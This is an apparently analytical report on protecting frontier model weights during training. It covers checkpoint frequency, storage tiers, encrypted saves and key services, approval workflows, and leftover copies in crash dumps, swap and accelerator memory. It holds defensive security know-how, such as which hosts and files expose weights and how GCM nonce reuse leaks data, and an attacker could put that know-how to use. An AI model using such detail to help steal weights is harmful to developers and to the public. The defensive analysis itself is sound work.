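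A defender could try to reduce this by saving less often, but the run would lose more time to failures, especially on a large cluster. Solar Open, which trained on a small cluster, saved every 134 minutes for most of its run, three times the interval the rule recommends, and lost 2.2% of its time instead of 1.3%. Tripling the interval on the example cluster would raise the loss from 10.5% to 17.6%, equivalent to switching off another 1,150 accelerators.

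The rule ignores the time a restart takes. *SPARe* gives an alternative formula for runs that lose most of their time to restarts, with $R$ for the restart time:

$$T = \delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 2\,\delta\,(M + R)}$$

For the example run with a ten-minute restart, this gives 20.5 minutes, close to the Young–Daly result. With a failure every 18 minutes, it gives 8.5 minutes, compared with 6 from Young–Daly.

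At that failure rate, periodic saving barely works. Meta writes a full checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so saves are 33 minutes apart. If failures happen at random every 18 minutes on average, a synchronous run would reach the next save without a failure about one time in six. At ten minutes each, restarts would leave only 44% of the time for training, and some of that would go to repeating lost work. Developers of the largest runs therefore have a strong reason to keep more recent copies closer to the accelerators.

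### One checkpoint on its way to storage

Writing directly from the accelerators to remote storage would be slow. *FFTrainer* (2025), another paper on recovery, points out that the eight accelerators in a host share a storage connection that is often slower than the training network. A save therefore usually passes through several tiers of storage.

A checkpoint starts in accelerator memory, where the training state changes at every step. Each of the 2,048 hosts in the example copies its accelerators' pieces, 5.9 GB in all, into a buffer in host memory. Solar Open's software reserved such a buffer when training began and reused it for every save. Unless the software clears the buffer, the pieces stay there until the next save overwrites them, 19 minutes later in the example, although writing them out takes only a minute. The data also passes through the page cache, where the operating system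 keeps recent file contents in memory, so a host may briefly hold the same pieces twice.

Some systems then send a copy to another host. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service that automatically copies checkpoints to the memory of neighbouring machines, as described in *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*. According to AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing*, the service opens nine network ports on every machine in the cluster to do this. AWS restricts access to these ports by default, but each machine now runs another program that handles weights and listens to the network.

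ByteDance has each host send its backup to a machine outside the group it works with. This is because ByteDance's software removes the whole group when one machine is faulty and engineers can't tell which. ByteDance also writes checkpoints to flash disks inside the hosts, partly because its remote storage had caused failures.

Checkpoints next go to the shared file system, which every machine in the run can reach, and accumulate there. The Solar Open run saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each in 55 days, and storage use grew from 450 TB to 963 TB. All 523 would have taken about 680 TB, so the team seems to have kept most of them.

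Checkpoints often end up in object storage, a cheaper and very durable service for large files. AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* gives sample code that saves to memory every 10 steps and to object storage every 50. If that storage is outside the weight enclave, the whole checkpoint has to cross the enclave's boundary. AWS warns that the storage location becomes part of the cluster's trust boundary, although its concern is that a tampered checkpoint could run malicious code when the cluster loads it.

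For the example run, the copies add up as follows if it uses every tier:

| Place | Copies of the training state | How long each lasts | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 1, plus 64 working copies of the weights | One step, about 10 seconds | Nothing |
| Memory of the same host | 1, briefly 2 | Until the next save, about 19 minutes | A crash of the training program |
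| Memory of another host | 1 | Until the next save | Loss of one machine |
| Flash disk in a host | 1 or more | Until a later save replaces it or someone deletes it | A restart of the machine |
| Shared file system | Up to 76 a day | Days to months, depending on what the team keeps | Loss of the cluster's memory |
| Object storage | Selected saves | As long as the developer wants | Loss of the file system |

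The copies in memory are numerous but short-lived, and an attacker would have to collect the pieces from many hosts at once. The file system is the more attractive target because it gathers all the pieces in one place and keeps them. Keeping just one checkpoint a day from a 75-day run would leave 75 complete copies, or 900 TB.

### Keeping copies in memory

Asynchronous checkpointing, now common, greatly shortens the pause for each save because the accelerators wait only while their data moves to host memory. The host then writes the data to storage in the background. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that saving a model with 175 billion weights from 4,096 accelerators used to take 200 seconds on average. The asynchronous system it describes, built at ByteDance, cut the pause in training by a factor of 54 on average.

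Shorter pauses have a drawback for a defender because they make it worthwhile to save more often. If the pause in the example falls from 60 seconds to 0.6, the Young–Daly interval drops to under two minutes, and the average flow to storage rises from 10.5 GB/s to 105 GB/s.

Some systems save at every step, but only to memory and local disks. For each host in the example, that means moving 5.9 GB every ten seconds, a small load for modern links. Wan, Liu and colleagues do this at ByteDance. The accelerators send out their state while they calculate, in the gaps between their other messages. The software alternates between two buffers so that one complete save always survives.

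*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the copies of the weights that data parallelism already provides. Other hosts with the same shard still have a failed host's weights, so each host keeps its full state in its own memory and sends only its optimizer state to another machine. When a host fails, a spare replaces it and collects the weights and optimizer state from the surviving machines, while the rest of the job waits without shutting down.

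Meta's new design treats each group of accelerators that holds a complete model as a unit that may fail. The other groups continue training while one recovers. The recovering group fetches its state from healthy groups, whose accelerators copy it to host memory and send it on request. Since state is the same in every group, only one group needs to write checkpoints to storage.

This saves storage traffic, but it creates a service that sends a complete training state to any group that seems to be recovering. With a failure every 18 minutes, such transfers would happen about 80 times a day, so an unauthorized one would not stand out. I would want the healthy machines to require attestation before sending the state, but Salpekar and colleagues don't discuss this.

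*Leto* avoids most of the copying. Kim and colleagues observe that many failures crash the training program but leave the hardware usable; at ByteDance, retrying fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. In their system, a separate program owns the memory that holds the training state, so the state survives a crash and a standby trainer, started in advance, can take over. Host memory holds only parity data, redundant numbers from which the system can rebuild damaged parts. If a machine itself breaks, the run still needs an ordinary checkpoint. The design helps secrecy by adding little new data, but hurts it by deliberately keeping weights in memory after the program using them has crashed.

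### Rebuilding the state from gradients

Checkmate takes the accelerators out of the saving process altogether. Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, in *Checkmate*, start from the fact that a checkpoint plus the next step's gradients determines the next checkpoint. The gradients already cross the network in the all-reduce, so the system copies them there:

1. The training machines mark each piece of the final, summed gradient once per step.
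2. A programmable network switch sends marked data both to its normal destination and to a small group of ordinary servers, called shadow nodes.
3. The shadow nodes hold their own copy of the weights and Adam's averages, and apply the same update as the accelerators.

After every step, the shadow nodes hold a complete and current checkpoint, produced without using any accelerator time. In a test with a small image model, the weights and averages on the shadow nodes matched those in training to eight decimal places. The test also confirms that recorded gradients can bring a stolen old checkpoint up to date.

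Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that a run like Llama 3, with 405 billion weights on 16,000 accelerators, would need at most 128 shadow nodes, and that the extra servers and network parts would cost about 0.31% as much as the training cluster. In their simulation, accelerator time wasted on saves and repeated work falls from over 300,000 hours to about 4,400. These are projections from a 16-machine test.

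The method also doesn't yet fit the example run. With a sharded optimizer, the accelerators send each other new weights, and the switch would have to copy those instead. The shadow nodes would then have to work out Adam's averages from the change in the weights, and that calculation can have two solutions. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave this to future work. If the accelerators encrypted their traffic to each other, the shadow nodes would also need the keys.

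| Design | Largest test | Result | Effect on copies to guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, Liu and colleagues: every step to memory and flash | 16,384 accelerators, 256 billion weights | Less than 0.9% of computing efficiency lost | More: in the host, in another host and on disk |
| Xie and colleagues: every step to memory | 512 accelerators; models of up to 65 billion weights | No measurable slowdown; recovery in about 40 seconds | More: full state in the host, optimizer state in another |
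| Salpekar and colleagues: recovery from healthy groups | 98,000 accelerators | Pause per failure cut from 10 minutes to 3 | Few lasting copies, but frequent transfers on request |
| Kim and colleagues: state stays in accelerator memory | 72 accelerators | Recovery 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing rivals | Little more: parity data in host memory |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues: gradients copied at the switch | 12 training machines, 13 billion weights | No measurable slowdown | One more complete copy, always current, on separate servers |

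None of these designs reliably removes copies, and most add them. They differ in where the copies end up, which I think matters more than the number. Copies in the memory of 2,048 training hosts add little risk if an attacker on those hosts could already read the accelerators. Shadow nodes concentrate the model on a few hundred servers or fewer, which is worse if someone breaks in. But those servers run one simple, unchanging program and nobody needs to log in to them, so a developer could lock them down much more tightly than the training hosts. All five designs still need occasional checkpoints on durable storage, in case the whole cluster loses power.

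### Who else reads the checkpoints

If checkpoints served only for recovery, they would be fairly easy to protect. Only the training run would read them, on machines that already hold the weights, and the developer could delete each one soon after writing the next.

Many other people and programs also use checkpoints. Wan, Han and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different number or layout of accelerators. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move a model to another training stage, and 19,844 times for evaluation. About 95% of the cases served a purpose other than resuming pretraining. The counts include image and video models, and they understate recovery because resuming a run on an unchanged layout needs no rearrangement.

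Evaluation teams test intermediate checkpoints, usually on separate accelerators, to see whether the model is improving. Fine-tuning teams start from a pretrained checkpoint, often several times with different data. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings, need the weights themselves, and a release team sends the finished version to the machines that serve users. Debugging can also require reading the weights. Engineers at Meta traced one fault to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They now repeat short stretches of training on single machines and compare the resulting checkpoints to find faulty hardware.

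Each of these uses puts copies of the checkpoint on other machines, under other people's accounts, and the copies have to last for weeks because the next team may not be ready. ByteDance's older method added more copies, since a separate job downloaded each checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new version that suited only one layout. Wan, Han and colleagues replaced this with software that rearranges the pieces while loading them. They did it for speed, but it also leaves fewer files to guard.

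Resuming a run requires the latest full training state, but evaluation and release require only the working weights, which take up 2 TB instead of 12 in the example. A developer could therefore keep the full checkpoints where only the training job can read them, and have an approved job produce a weights-only copy when another team needs one. The two kinds of file can then have different encryption and access rules.

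Even the weights-only copy is far too large to send through a 25 kbit/s exit, so evaluation, fine-tuning and interpretability work have to move inside the enclave, with their own accelerators and approved software. This will annoy researchers who like to try a new test the same afternoon, and it is probably the largest everyday drawback of confining checkpoints.

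## Encrypted checkpoints and controlled storage paths

The example run writes about 76 checkpoints a day, each 12 TB, to storage that many machines and teams can reach. Encryption makes those files useless to anyone without the key. A key is only 32 bytes, so a developer can keep it inside one small, closely guarded device, which would be impossible for the checkpoints. But every few hours a machine fails and the job has to reload its last checkpoint, so it must be able to get the keys without waiting for a person.

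### One encrypted save

Envelope encryption is the usual way to protect checkpoints. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a master key that never leaves a hardware security module encrypts, or wraps, the data key. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a set of security guidelines, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in such a module. RAND asks for 256-bit encryption and a key management system at SL2 and above.

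In a training run, a save could work like this:

1. Each accelerator proves through attestation that it is genuine and runs approved software. It then asks a key service, a small program in front of the hardware module, for a data key.
2. The module creates a random 256-bit key $K$ for that accelerator's shard. It returns $K$ over an encrypted connection, along with a wrapped copy $W = \mathrm{Wrap}_M(K)$, where $M$ is the master key.
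3. The accelerator cuts its shard into chunks, encrypts each chunk and erases $K$.
4. The host passes the encrypted chunks and $W$ to storage. It can't read either.
5. Once all the shards have arrived, the key service signs a manifest, a list with the step number and a hash of every shard.

To restore the checkpoint, each accelerator attests again and sends $W$ to the key service. The service unwraps $W$ and returns $K$ only if the developer has approved this job to read this checkpoint.

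For the chunks, the standard choice is AES-256-GCM, which hides data and also detects changes to it:

$$(C, T) = \mathrm{GCM}_K(N, A, P)$$

Here $P$ is the readable chunk, $C$ is the encrypted chunk, and $T$ is a 16-byte tag that the reader checks before using the data. The nonce $N$ is a 12-byte number that must differ for every chunk encrypted with the same key. The label $A$ stays readable, but the tag also covers it. If the label contains the run, the save, the shard and the chunk number, the check fails when someone moves a genuine chunk to the wrong place.

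NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* is written for companies that run encrypted models in protected virtual machines, but its rules for releasing keys also suit training. The attestation must answer a fresh random challenge so that an attacker can't reuse an old report. If anything doesn't match the policy, the key service must refuse to release the key. It must also log each release without recording keys or weights.

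RAND's SL4 rule that the key must never leave the protected hardware that runs the model doesn't work for checkpoints. A checkpoint must remain readable even if the machine that wrote it is lost, so at least one other trusted device must be able to recover its key.

### Thousands of writers and one key

It would be simpler to give all 16,384 accelerators the same data key, but then they could easily repeat a nonce. GCM turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the data by exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which flips a data bit wherever the stream has a 1. If two chunks share a key and a nonce, they share the stream, and it cancels out:

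$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

If two checkpoint chunks are encrypted with the same key and nonce, someone who has both encrypted chunks and a readable copy of the older one, $P_1$, perhaps from a forgotten backup, can compute the newer one, $P_2$, without the key. The repeated nonce also lets an attacker work out the secret value used to compute the authentication tags and forge chunks that pass the check.

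If every accelerator numbers its own chunks from zero under a shared key, the first save repeats each nonce thousands of times. Random nonces are much safer, but the GCM standard limits them to $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) per key to keep accidental repeats very unlikely. With 1 MB chunks, the example run encrypts 12 million chunks per save and would reach that limit in less than five days.

Using a separate key for each shard of each save keeps any nonce from being used twice with the same key, even if each accelerator counts its nonces from zero. The keys have to be random rather than computed from the step number. After a crash, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats some steps, so it may save the same step twice. Unless the repeated arithmetic is identical to the last bit, keys computed from the step number would then encrypt two slightly different versions of the weights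 with the same key and nonces.

Using a separate key for each shard requires about 1.2 million new keys a day. That is a lot of requests but very little data, and the module can reduce its workload by creating one random key per save and computing the shard keys from it internally.

### Four places to encrypt

| Where encryption happens | What it protects against | Who can still read the weights |
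|---|---|---|
| Disk | Stolen or carelessly discarded drives | The storage server, its administrators, every account with read permission, and anyone tapping an unencrypted storage network |
| Storage server | The same, plus people who can copy the raw disks while they are running | The same as above, plus whoever controls the server's keys |
| Host | Storage administrators, the storage company and network taps | The host's operating system and whoever controls it |
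| Accelerator | All of these, including a compromised host | Approved software on the accelerator, and anyone who can get the key service to release the keys |

Encryption on the disk or storage server is easy to turn on, and users don't notice it because the server automatically decrypts files for any account with permission. That includes stolen accounts, so this encryption protects well against someone who steals the drives but hardly at all against the intruders that RAND's higher security levels address.

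Encrypting checkpoints on the host is a much bigger improvement, since the storage system never receives readable weights or usable keys. AWS warns customers to choose storage location names carefully to avoid "potential bucket hijacking", in which someone else gains control of the location a job writes to. If the host encrypts the checkpoint first, the hijacker receives only unreadable data.

At SL4 the host may be hostile, which leaves the accelerator to encrypt the checkpoint. Current NVIDIA systems fall between the last two rows of the table. The accelerator encrypts whatever leaves the chip, but the confidential virtual machine on the host has the session key and decrypts the data before encrypting it again for storage. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can read the checkpoint while it is decrypted. The end-to-end encryption that Thiergart and colleagues require of accelerators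 would prevent this.

### What the encryption costs

The example run writes 10.5 GB/s on average, but all of it comes in bursts. Saving 12 TB in 60 seconds takes 200 GB/s.

*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted version of safetensors, a common file format for weights. A model that occupied 62 GiB of accelerator memory took 112 seconds to load from encrypted files, or about 0.6 GB/s. This is a pessimistic estimate of encryption speed because the time includes reading the files as well as decrypting them. At this speed, encrypting the average flow would take 18 machines, and encrypting the burst would take about 340. If the cluster's 2,048 hosts share the burst, each would need ten seconds to encrypt its 5.9 GB, which fits within the 60 seconds available.

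Dedicated encryption code is much faster. Asad and Grunseid describe an encrypted path on which one processor core handles roughly 10 GB/s. At that rate, the whole cluster needs the equivalent of one core on average and 20 during a burst, and each accelerator's 0.73 GB takes less than a tenth of a second. Storage systems can't compress encrypted files, but weights hardly compress anyway.

*CryptoTensors* also lets a developer encrypt only some parts of a model, but a frontier run has little reason to do this because encrypting everything adds so little overhead. The format can also load part of a file without reading the rest, which is more useful because jobs often resume on a different number of accelerators and need pieces of several old shards.

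The main drawback is that training now depends on the key service. With a failure every three hours, the run needs its keys about eight times a day, and if the service is down at one of those times, 16,384 accelerators sit idle until it returns. The developer therefore needs several hardware modules with the same master key, and must guard each one.

### A controlled path for reads, copies and deletion

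Even with encryption, a file system that everyone can browse is risky, because somebody will eventually need the readable weights and save a decrypted copy there for convenience. A stricter design has one write service, which accepts encrypted shards from the training job and stores them under new names. The service has no keys, and it can't overwrite or delete a finished checkpoint.

No one has an account that can read the checkpoint files. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, proposes limiting the number of people who can access weights on their own. It notes that this requires interfaces for ordinary machine-learning work. Without them, engineers would need direct access to do their jobs.

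An evaluation team that needs a checkpoint would send a copy service a request naming the checkpoint, the machines that will receive it, the purpose and an end date. Several people would have to approve the request. RAND warns that exceptions can undermine an approval rule, such as a button that forces a change through or a way to open the files directly. The key service should therefore check the approvers' signatures itself. If it relied on a ticketing website to check them, an attacker who controlled the website could approve any request.

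Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual approval through such a workflow or through split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a secret. At least one of the two approvers must come from the small group of staff with the highest clearance. Their draft includes NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes it harder for two people to conspire. Changes to the release rules need the same protection, since an attacker could otherwise change the rules and skip the approval. At SL4, RAND calls for a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to code that handles weights, so that several people have time to object. The same delay would suit changes to the key service's rules.

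The training job needs standing permission to read checkpoints because it restarts eight times a day, sometimes in the middle of the night, and nobody can approve each restart by hand. This permission makes the job the most tempting route for an attacker. The developer can keep the permission narrow by granting it only to the approved program on registered machines, and only for the latest checkpoint.

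The key service's log can also help detect theft. One extra 12 TB read might go unnoticed in heavy storage traffic, but nobody can decrypt a full checkpoint without requesting the keys to 16,384 shards. If such requests arrive while training is running normally, something is wrong. RAND wants the logs at SL4 to go over a one-way link to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. It also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when opened, although many experts consider such traps ineffective.

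Without automatic expiry, a 75-day run would leave 5,700 checkpoints, or 68,000 TB. Keeping the last three saves and one a day for a week would leave ten, or 120 TB. Keeping daily checkpoints for much less than a week would be risky, because engineers sometimes notice damage to the weights only days later and have to restore an earlier checkpoint.

Erasing a 12 TB checkpoint from many drives, along with every replica and backup, is slow and hard to verify. Destroying the key immediately makes every encrypted copy unreadable, wherever it is stored. However, deleting the wrapped keys stored beside the checkpoint is not enough, because the backups also contain them and the master key can still decrypt those copies.

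It is better for the module to use a new wrapping key each day and destroy it when that day's checkpoints expire. Before then, the module rewraps the keys of any checkpoint worth keeping. This involves about half a megabyte of keys, and the 12 TB stay in place. The old key must also be deleted from the module's backups. Destroying keys does not affect unencrypted copies that someone has already made.

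### Tampered, outdated and executable files

An attacker who can write to the storage might want to damage the model instead of stealing it. GCM's tags catch altered chunks, and the signed manifest catches missing shards or a mixture of shards from different saves.

An old checkpoint passes all these checks because it was genuine when the run wrote it. If someone secretly replaced the latest save with last week's, the developer would lose a week of computing. The swap might also bring back a flaw that engineers had since removed. To prevent this, the key service can record which save is newest and withhold keys for older ones. Engineers sometimes go back on purpose, for example when training has become unstable, so the service needs an exception that two people can approve.

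Some checkpoint file formats can also carry malicious code. Many Python programs save data with the pickle module, which writes files containing instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a malicious file runs the attacker's code on a machine that has the weights in memory and permission to fetch keys. AWS warns about tampered checkpoints because its checkpoint service uses pickle to load data from object storage. It advises customers to give access only to the training cluster's own accounts and to log who uses the files.

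A format such as safetensors is safer because it contains only numbers and a short description of them. Weights fit this format easily, but full checkpoints are harder to store this way because developers often save settings and the position in the training data as Python objects. They have to rewrite the code that saves those objects.

Whatever the format, the loading program should check the tag and the manifest before interpreting any of the contents. This check stops an outsider with write access, but not a compromised training machine, which can encrypt a malicious file with a genuine key. If the file uses pickle, the attacker's code then runs on each machine that loads the checkpoint, including the evaluation team's.

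### Machines that are entitled to the key

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit to it, but not from a compromised machine that has permission to decrypt them. An attacker inside an approved program can request the keys, and the request will look like an ordinary restart in the log. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the program is on the approved list.

The developer can limit what a compromised host exposes by having the key service give each accelerator only the key to its own shard. One host would then get the keys to 8 of the 16,384 shards. The service also has to record which host received which keys. Otherwise, an attacker could claim a different position in the training job after every restart and collect more keys.

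This works well for the training cluster but badly for the smaller groups of machines that use finished checkpoints. The 2 TB of working weights fit on 11 B200 accelerators, so an evaluation job could run on two hosts that together are entitled to every key. A sensible attacker would target those two hosts rather than the 2,048 training hosts, so they need at least as much protection as the training cluster, even though evaluation tends to look less sensitive.

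### Keys that nobody can recover

At SL5, RAND wants no alternative way to retrieve any key that protects the weights, so if the developer loses the key, the data are lost forever. The reason is presumably that a recovery procedure is a second way in, and attackers look for the weaker of the two. One of RAND's examples is the password company LastPass, where attackers got in through outdated media software on an employee's personal computer and took a corporate vault of secrets.

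However, losing a run would waste a lot of computation. In the example, 16,384 accelerators working for 75 days do as much work as a single chip would in about 3,400 years. Developers will be reluctant to protect that work with a key that one faulty device or mistaken command could destroy.

Losing the master key during a run is less dangerous than it looks, because the training state is still in the accelerators and the developer can create a new key and save again. If a machine failed before that save, the developer would usually lose part of Adam's averages, but the weights would survive in other copies. The developer would lose the run only if the key disappeared and the whole cluster lost power before the next good save. An electrical fault could cause both, since security modules erase their keys when they detect tampering and a fault might trigger that response. The modules therefore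 need to be in separate rooms with separate power, and the key service should test every minute whether they can still unwrap a key.

Losing the encryption key is a greater risk once the run ends, because the finished model may then exist only as encrypted files and would be lost with the key.

A common compromise is to split the master key among several people with Shamir's secret sharing. To let any three of five people recover the key $M$, the module picks two random numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a large prime $p$, and gives person $i$ the value $f(i)$ of

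$$f(x) = M + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 \pmod p.$$

Three points determine the curve and therefore $M = f(0)$, whereas two points reveal nothing about it. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 10% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others. The chances for the whole key are then:

| Shares needed | Key lost | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 10% |
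| Any 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

The 10% figures are invented, but they show that choosing how many shares to require mostly trades one risk for the other. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the five holders work for the same company and probably keep their shares on the same kind of device, and a state could bribe or threaten several of them at once. To recover the key, they usually reassemble it on one machine, which must not be compromised.

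Read strictly, RAND's rule forbids this, because the shares are the kind of alternative access the rule is meant to remove. Several identical modules seem compatible with the rule, since they all enforce the same conditions and none offers easier access, although RAND doesn't discuss this.

Another compromise is a recovery procedure that takes a week and alerts everyone with an interest in the weights. It gives the developer time to stop a thief, but in a genuine emergency the cluster would sit idle for that week, nearly a tenth of the 75-day run.

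It seems sensible to treat checkpoints differently depending on how easily the developer could replace them. The run overwrites its routine saves within the hour, so their keys need no recovery route. The finished model may justify a split key, if its holders are few, well protected and watched. A developer who split the key would fall short of RAND's SL5 rule for its most valuable file, and should disclose that.

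### What companies say they do

Anthropic announced in 2025 that it requires two people to authorize access to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. According to its February 2026 risk report, technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Those systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

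These are sensible defences against stolen passwords. The hourly limit wouldn't do much on its own, because storage that can absorb 200 GB/s could probably deliver 2 TB of weights in well under an hour. The limits on outbound bandwidth therefore matter more. The report's list of ten notable controls doesn't mention encrypted checkpoints or key management. It may also be out of date, because rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later edition, lists the appendix on weight security among the parts that changed because of advances in AI hacking.

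Anthropic's February report also says these protections don't cover some attackers, including states with novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders", who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Engineers who repair training runs at night fit that description.

A cloud company may both store the encrypted files and run the key service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes this as a normal arrangement, in which the provider supplies virtual machines, accelerators, storage and key management, and the model's owner builds on them. Encryption then protects the weights from other customers and outside thieves, but it protects them from the provider only if the key hardware keeps its own operator out.

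*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host its weights, and that Anthropic probably can't withstand them. The post gives no evidence of a breach, but Anthropic does depend on its hosts. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* makes the model's provider jointly responsible for the encrypted files and leaves key release to a separate authority. A developer could be that authority by running its own hardware security modules, though it would then need staff who can keep them working around the clock.

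According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. RAND's rule for full copies at SL3 requires a senior executive's approval. These two measures are compatible only if other people must also approve each copy, and if no executive can replace those approvers or change the key service's rules alone.

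## Unplanned copies in crash dumps, local disks and uncleared memory

Destroying a checkpoint's key doesn't protect a readable copy that a crash or debugging session left on disk. RAND puts accidental leftovers, such as forgotten training checkpoints, in the same attack category as deliberate copies that the security team neither knew about nor properly protected.

### Crash dumps

A core dump is a file that records a program's memory, usually at the moment it crashes, so that engineers can work out what went wrong. According to AMD's *How to Produce a Core File from Your Program*, a crashing program writes one automatically unless the user has turned this off. The file lasts until someone deletes it.

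A dump from the host can include the buffer through which checkpoints pass, and therefore master weights and Adam's averages. It can also include data that the program has finished using. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested software that runs language models on personal computers by putting marked strings into prompts and then searching the host's memory. It found all the strings, including those from earlier requests, even though the accelerator had done much of the computing. The test concerned prompts, but weights and encryption keys could linger in the same way. A leaked key may be worse than a leaked shard, because it is tiny and may decrypt a much larger file elsewhere.

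Accelerators can write dumps too. On AMD hardware, an accelerator error produces an accelerator dump and then a host dump, according to *coremerge*, the manual for a tool that combines the two. NVIDIA's accelerator dumps are off by default, according to TotalView's debugger instructions, *GPU Core Dump Support*. But NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* shows that the option to leave accelerator memory out of a dump is also off by default. An engineer who turns on dumps to investigate a fault and changes no other setting therefore saves the weights as well.

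NVIDIA's default name for a dump file consists of the host's name and a process number, with no directory, so the dump normally ends up in the directory where the job started. On a cluster, that directory is often on the shared file system. A dump is dangerous because it turns memory that changes every ten seconds into a lasting file that many more accounts can reach. An intruder who already controls the host gains little from it.

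### One crashed host

Suppose one host in the trillion-weight example has eight B200 accelerators, each with 183 GB of usable memory, and it crashes with full dumps turned on.

| Contents of the accelerators' memory | Per accelerator | Per host |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 7.8 GB | 62.5 GB |
| Gradients, at four bytes each | 15.6 GB | 125 GB |
| Master weights and Adam's averages | 0.73 GB | 5.9 GB |
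| Activations, other data and free space | About 159 GB | About 1,270 GB |
| Full dump | 183 GB | About 1,460 GB |

The dump contains 62.5 GB of the model's 2,000 GB of working weights, or 3.1%. The master weights are more precise copies of the same weights, so they don't increase that share. With full sharding, the dump could contain more of the model than the host normally stores, because the accelerators repeatedly gather matrices from one another. Jain and colleagues note that PyTorch reserves accelerator memory in large blocks. It keeps those blocks for reuse, so a discarded matrix can stay there until something overwrites it.

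A dump from one host holds at most about 3.1% of the model, which is too little to run, but dumps accumulate. If crashes hit hosts at random, about 130 dumps would cover all 32 hosts' shares of the model. At eight failures a day, that takes a little over two weeks if every failure produces a dump and nobody deletes any. The shares would come from different days of training, so the assembled model might work badly.

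A run that hangs is more dangerous than one that crashes. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, a guide from an open-source project for running language models, describes how an engineer can trigger accelerator dumps by hand when a program is stuck. In a training run, the engineer may not know which accelerator is at fault and may want dumps from all of them. With memory included, those dumps would take up about 3,000 TB and contain all 64 copies of the weights, with every part from the same moment.

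A single failure can also leave a complete copy of the model in the hosts' core dumps. When one accelerator dies, the programs on the other hosts may abort too. If they all write core dumps that include their checkpoint buffers, the 2,048 files together contain a 12 TB checkpoint. Encrypting the checkpoint on the host wouldn't protect this copy, because the buffers hold the data before it is encrypted.

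### Swap, temporary files and machine images

Other copies come from ordinary system features and from engineers' daily work:

| Copy | What triggers it | What it may contain | How long it lasts | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap space | The host runs short of memory, and the operating system moves some of it to disk | Pieces of checkpoint buffers, keys | Until new data overwrites it, possibly after a restart | Turn swap off, or encrypt it with a new key at each start |
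| Shared memory | Programs on one host exchange data through a common area | Shards on their way to or from storage | Until a program deletes it or the host restarts | Clear it before and after each job |
| Staging files | Software collects or rearranges shards on a local flash disk | Whole shards | Until a program deletes them, which an interrupted job may never do | Encrypt the disk's temporary space |
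| Profiler traces | Engineers record timings to find slow operations | Mostly times, names and sizes, seldom weights | As long as the team keeps them | Store them inside the enclave and restrict what the profiler records |
| Saved tensors | Engineers save matrices to locate a numerical fault | Weights, gradients, activations | Often weeks | Save only to encrypted storage with an expiry date |
| Machine images | An administrator copies a configured machine's disk to set up others | Everything on that disk, including staging files and passwords | Months or years, on every machine made from it | Build images from approved software, never from a machine that has run a job |

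Deleting a staging file only marks its space as free, so the contents remain on the disk at first. Overwriting the file before deleting it doesn't reliably erase them on a flash disk, because the disk's controller writes the new data to different cells and erases the old ones later.

Machine images and disk backups can spread credentials as well as weights. RAND reports that Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data in 2023 through an access token that granted more permission than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstation disks that contained keys and passwords. A similar mistake with an image from a training host could expose both a shard of the weights and the credentials for accessing the other shards.

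### Why accelerator memory keeps its contents

Memory chips hold their values for as long as they have power. When a program ends, the driver that manages the accelerator's memory marks the program's space as free, but the values stay there until something overwrites them. To protect them, the driver has to clear the space when a program releases it or before another program receives it.

A B200 accelerator can write several terabytes per second, so clearing its 183 GB of main memory takes well under a second. Clearing everything is harder because an accelerator also has registers and small, fast memories beside its computing cores, and each needs its own clearing step. Accelerators descend from graphics chips, whose designers put speed first. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), which describes a flaw involving uncleared memory, the security company Trail of Bits says that security problems in graphics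 had generally not had significant consequences.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on some accelerators a program could read what another user's program had left in local memory, a small, fast area of memory. On one AMD graphics card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time a program ran on it. That was enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. Some of the leaked data were weights, but only a fraction of the model's, and Sorensen and Khlaaf used them to identify a model that anyone could already download.

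Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and coordinated the disclosure in January 2024:

| Vendor | Status at disclosure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Some devices affected | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Some devices affected | A firmware update for some of them |
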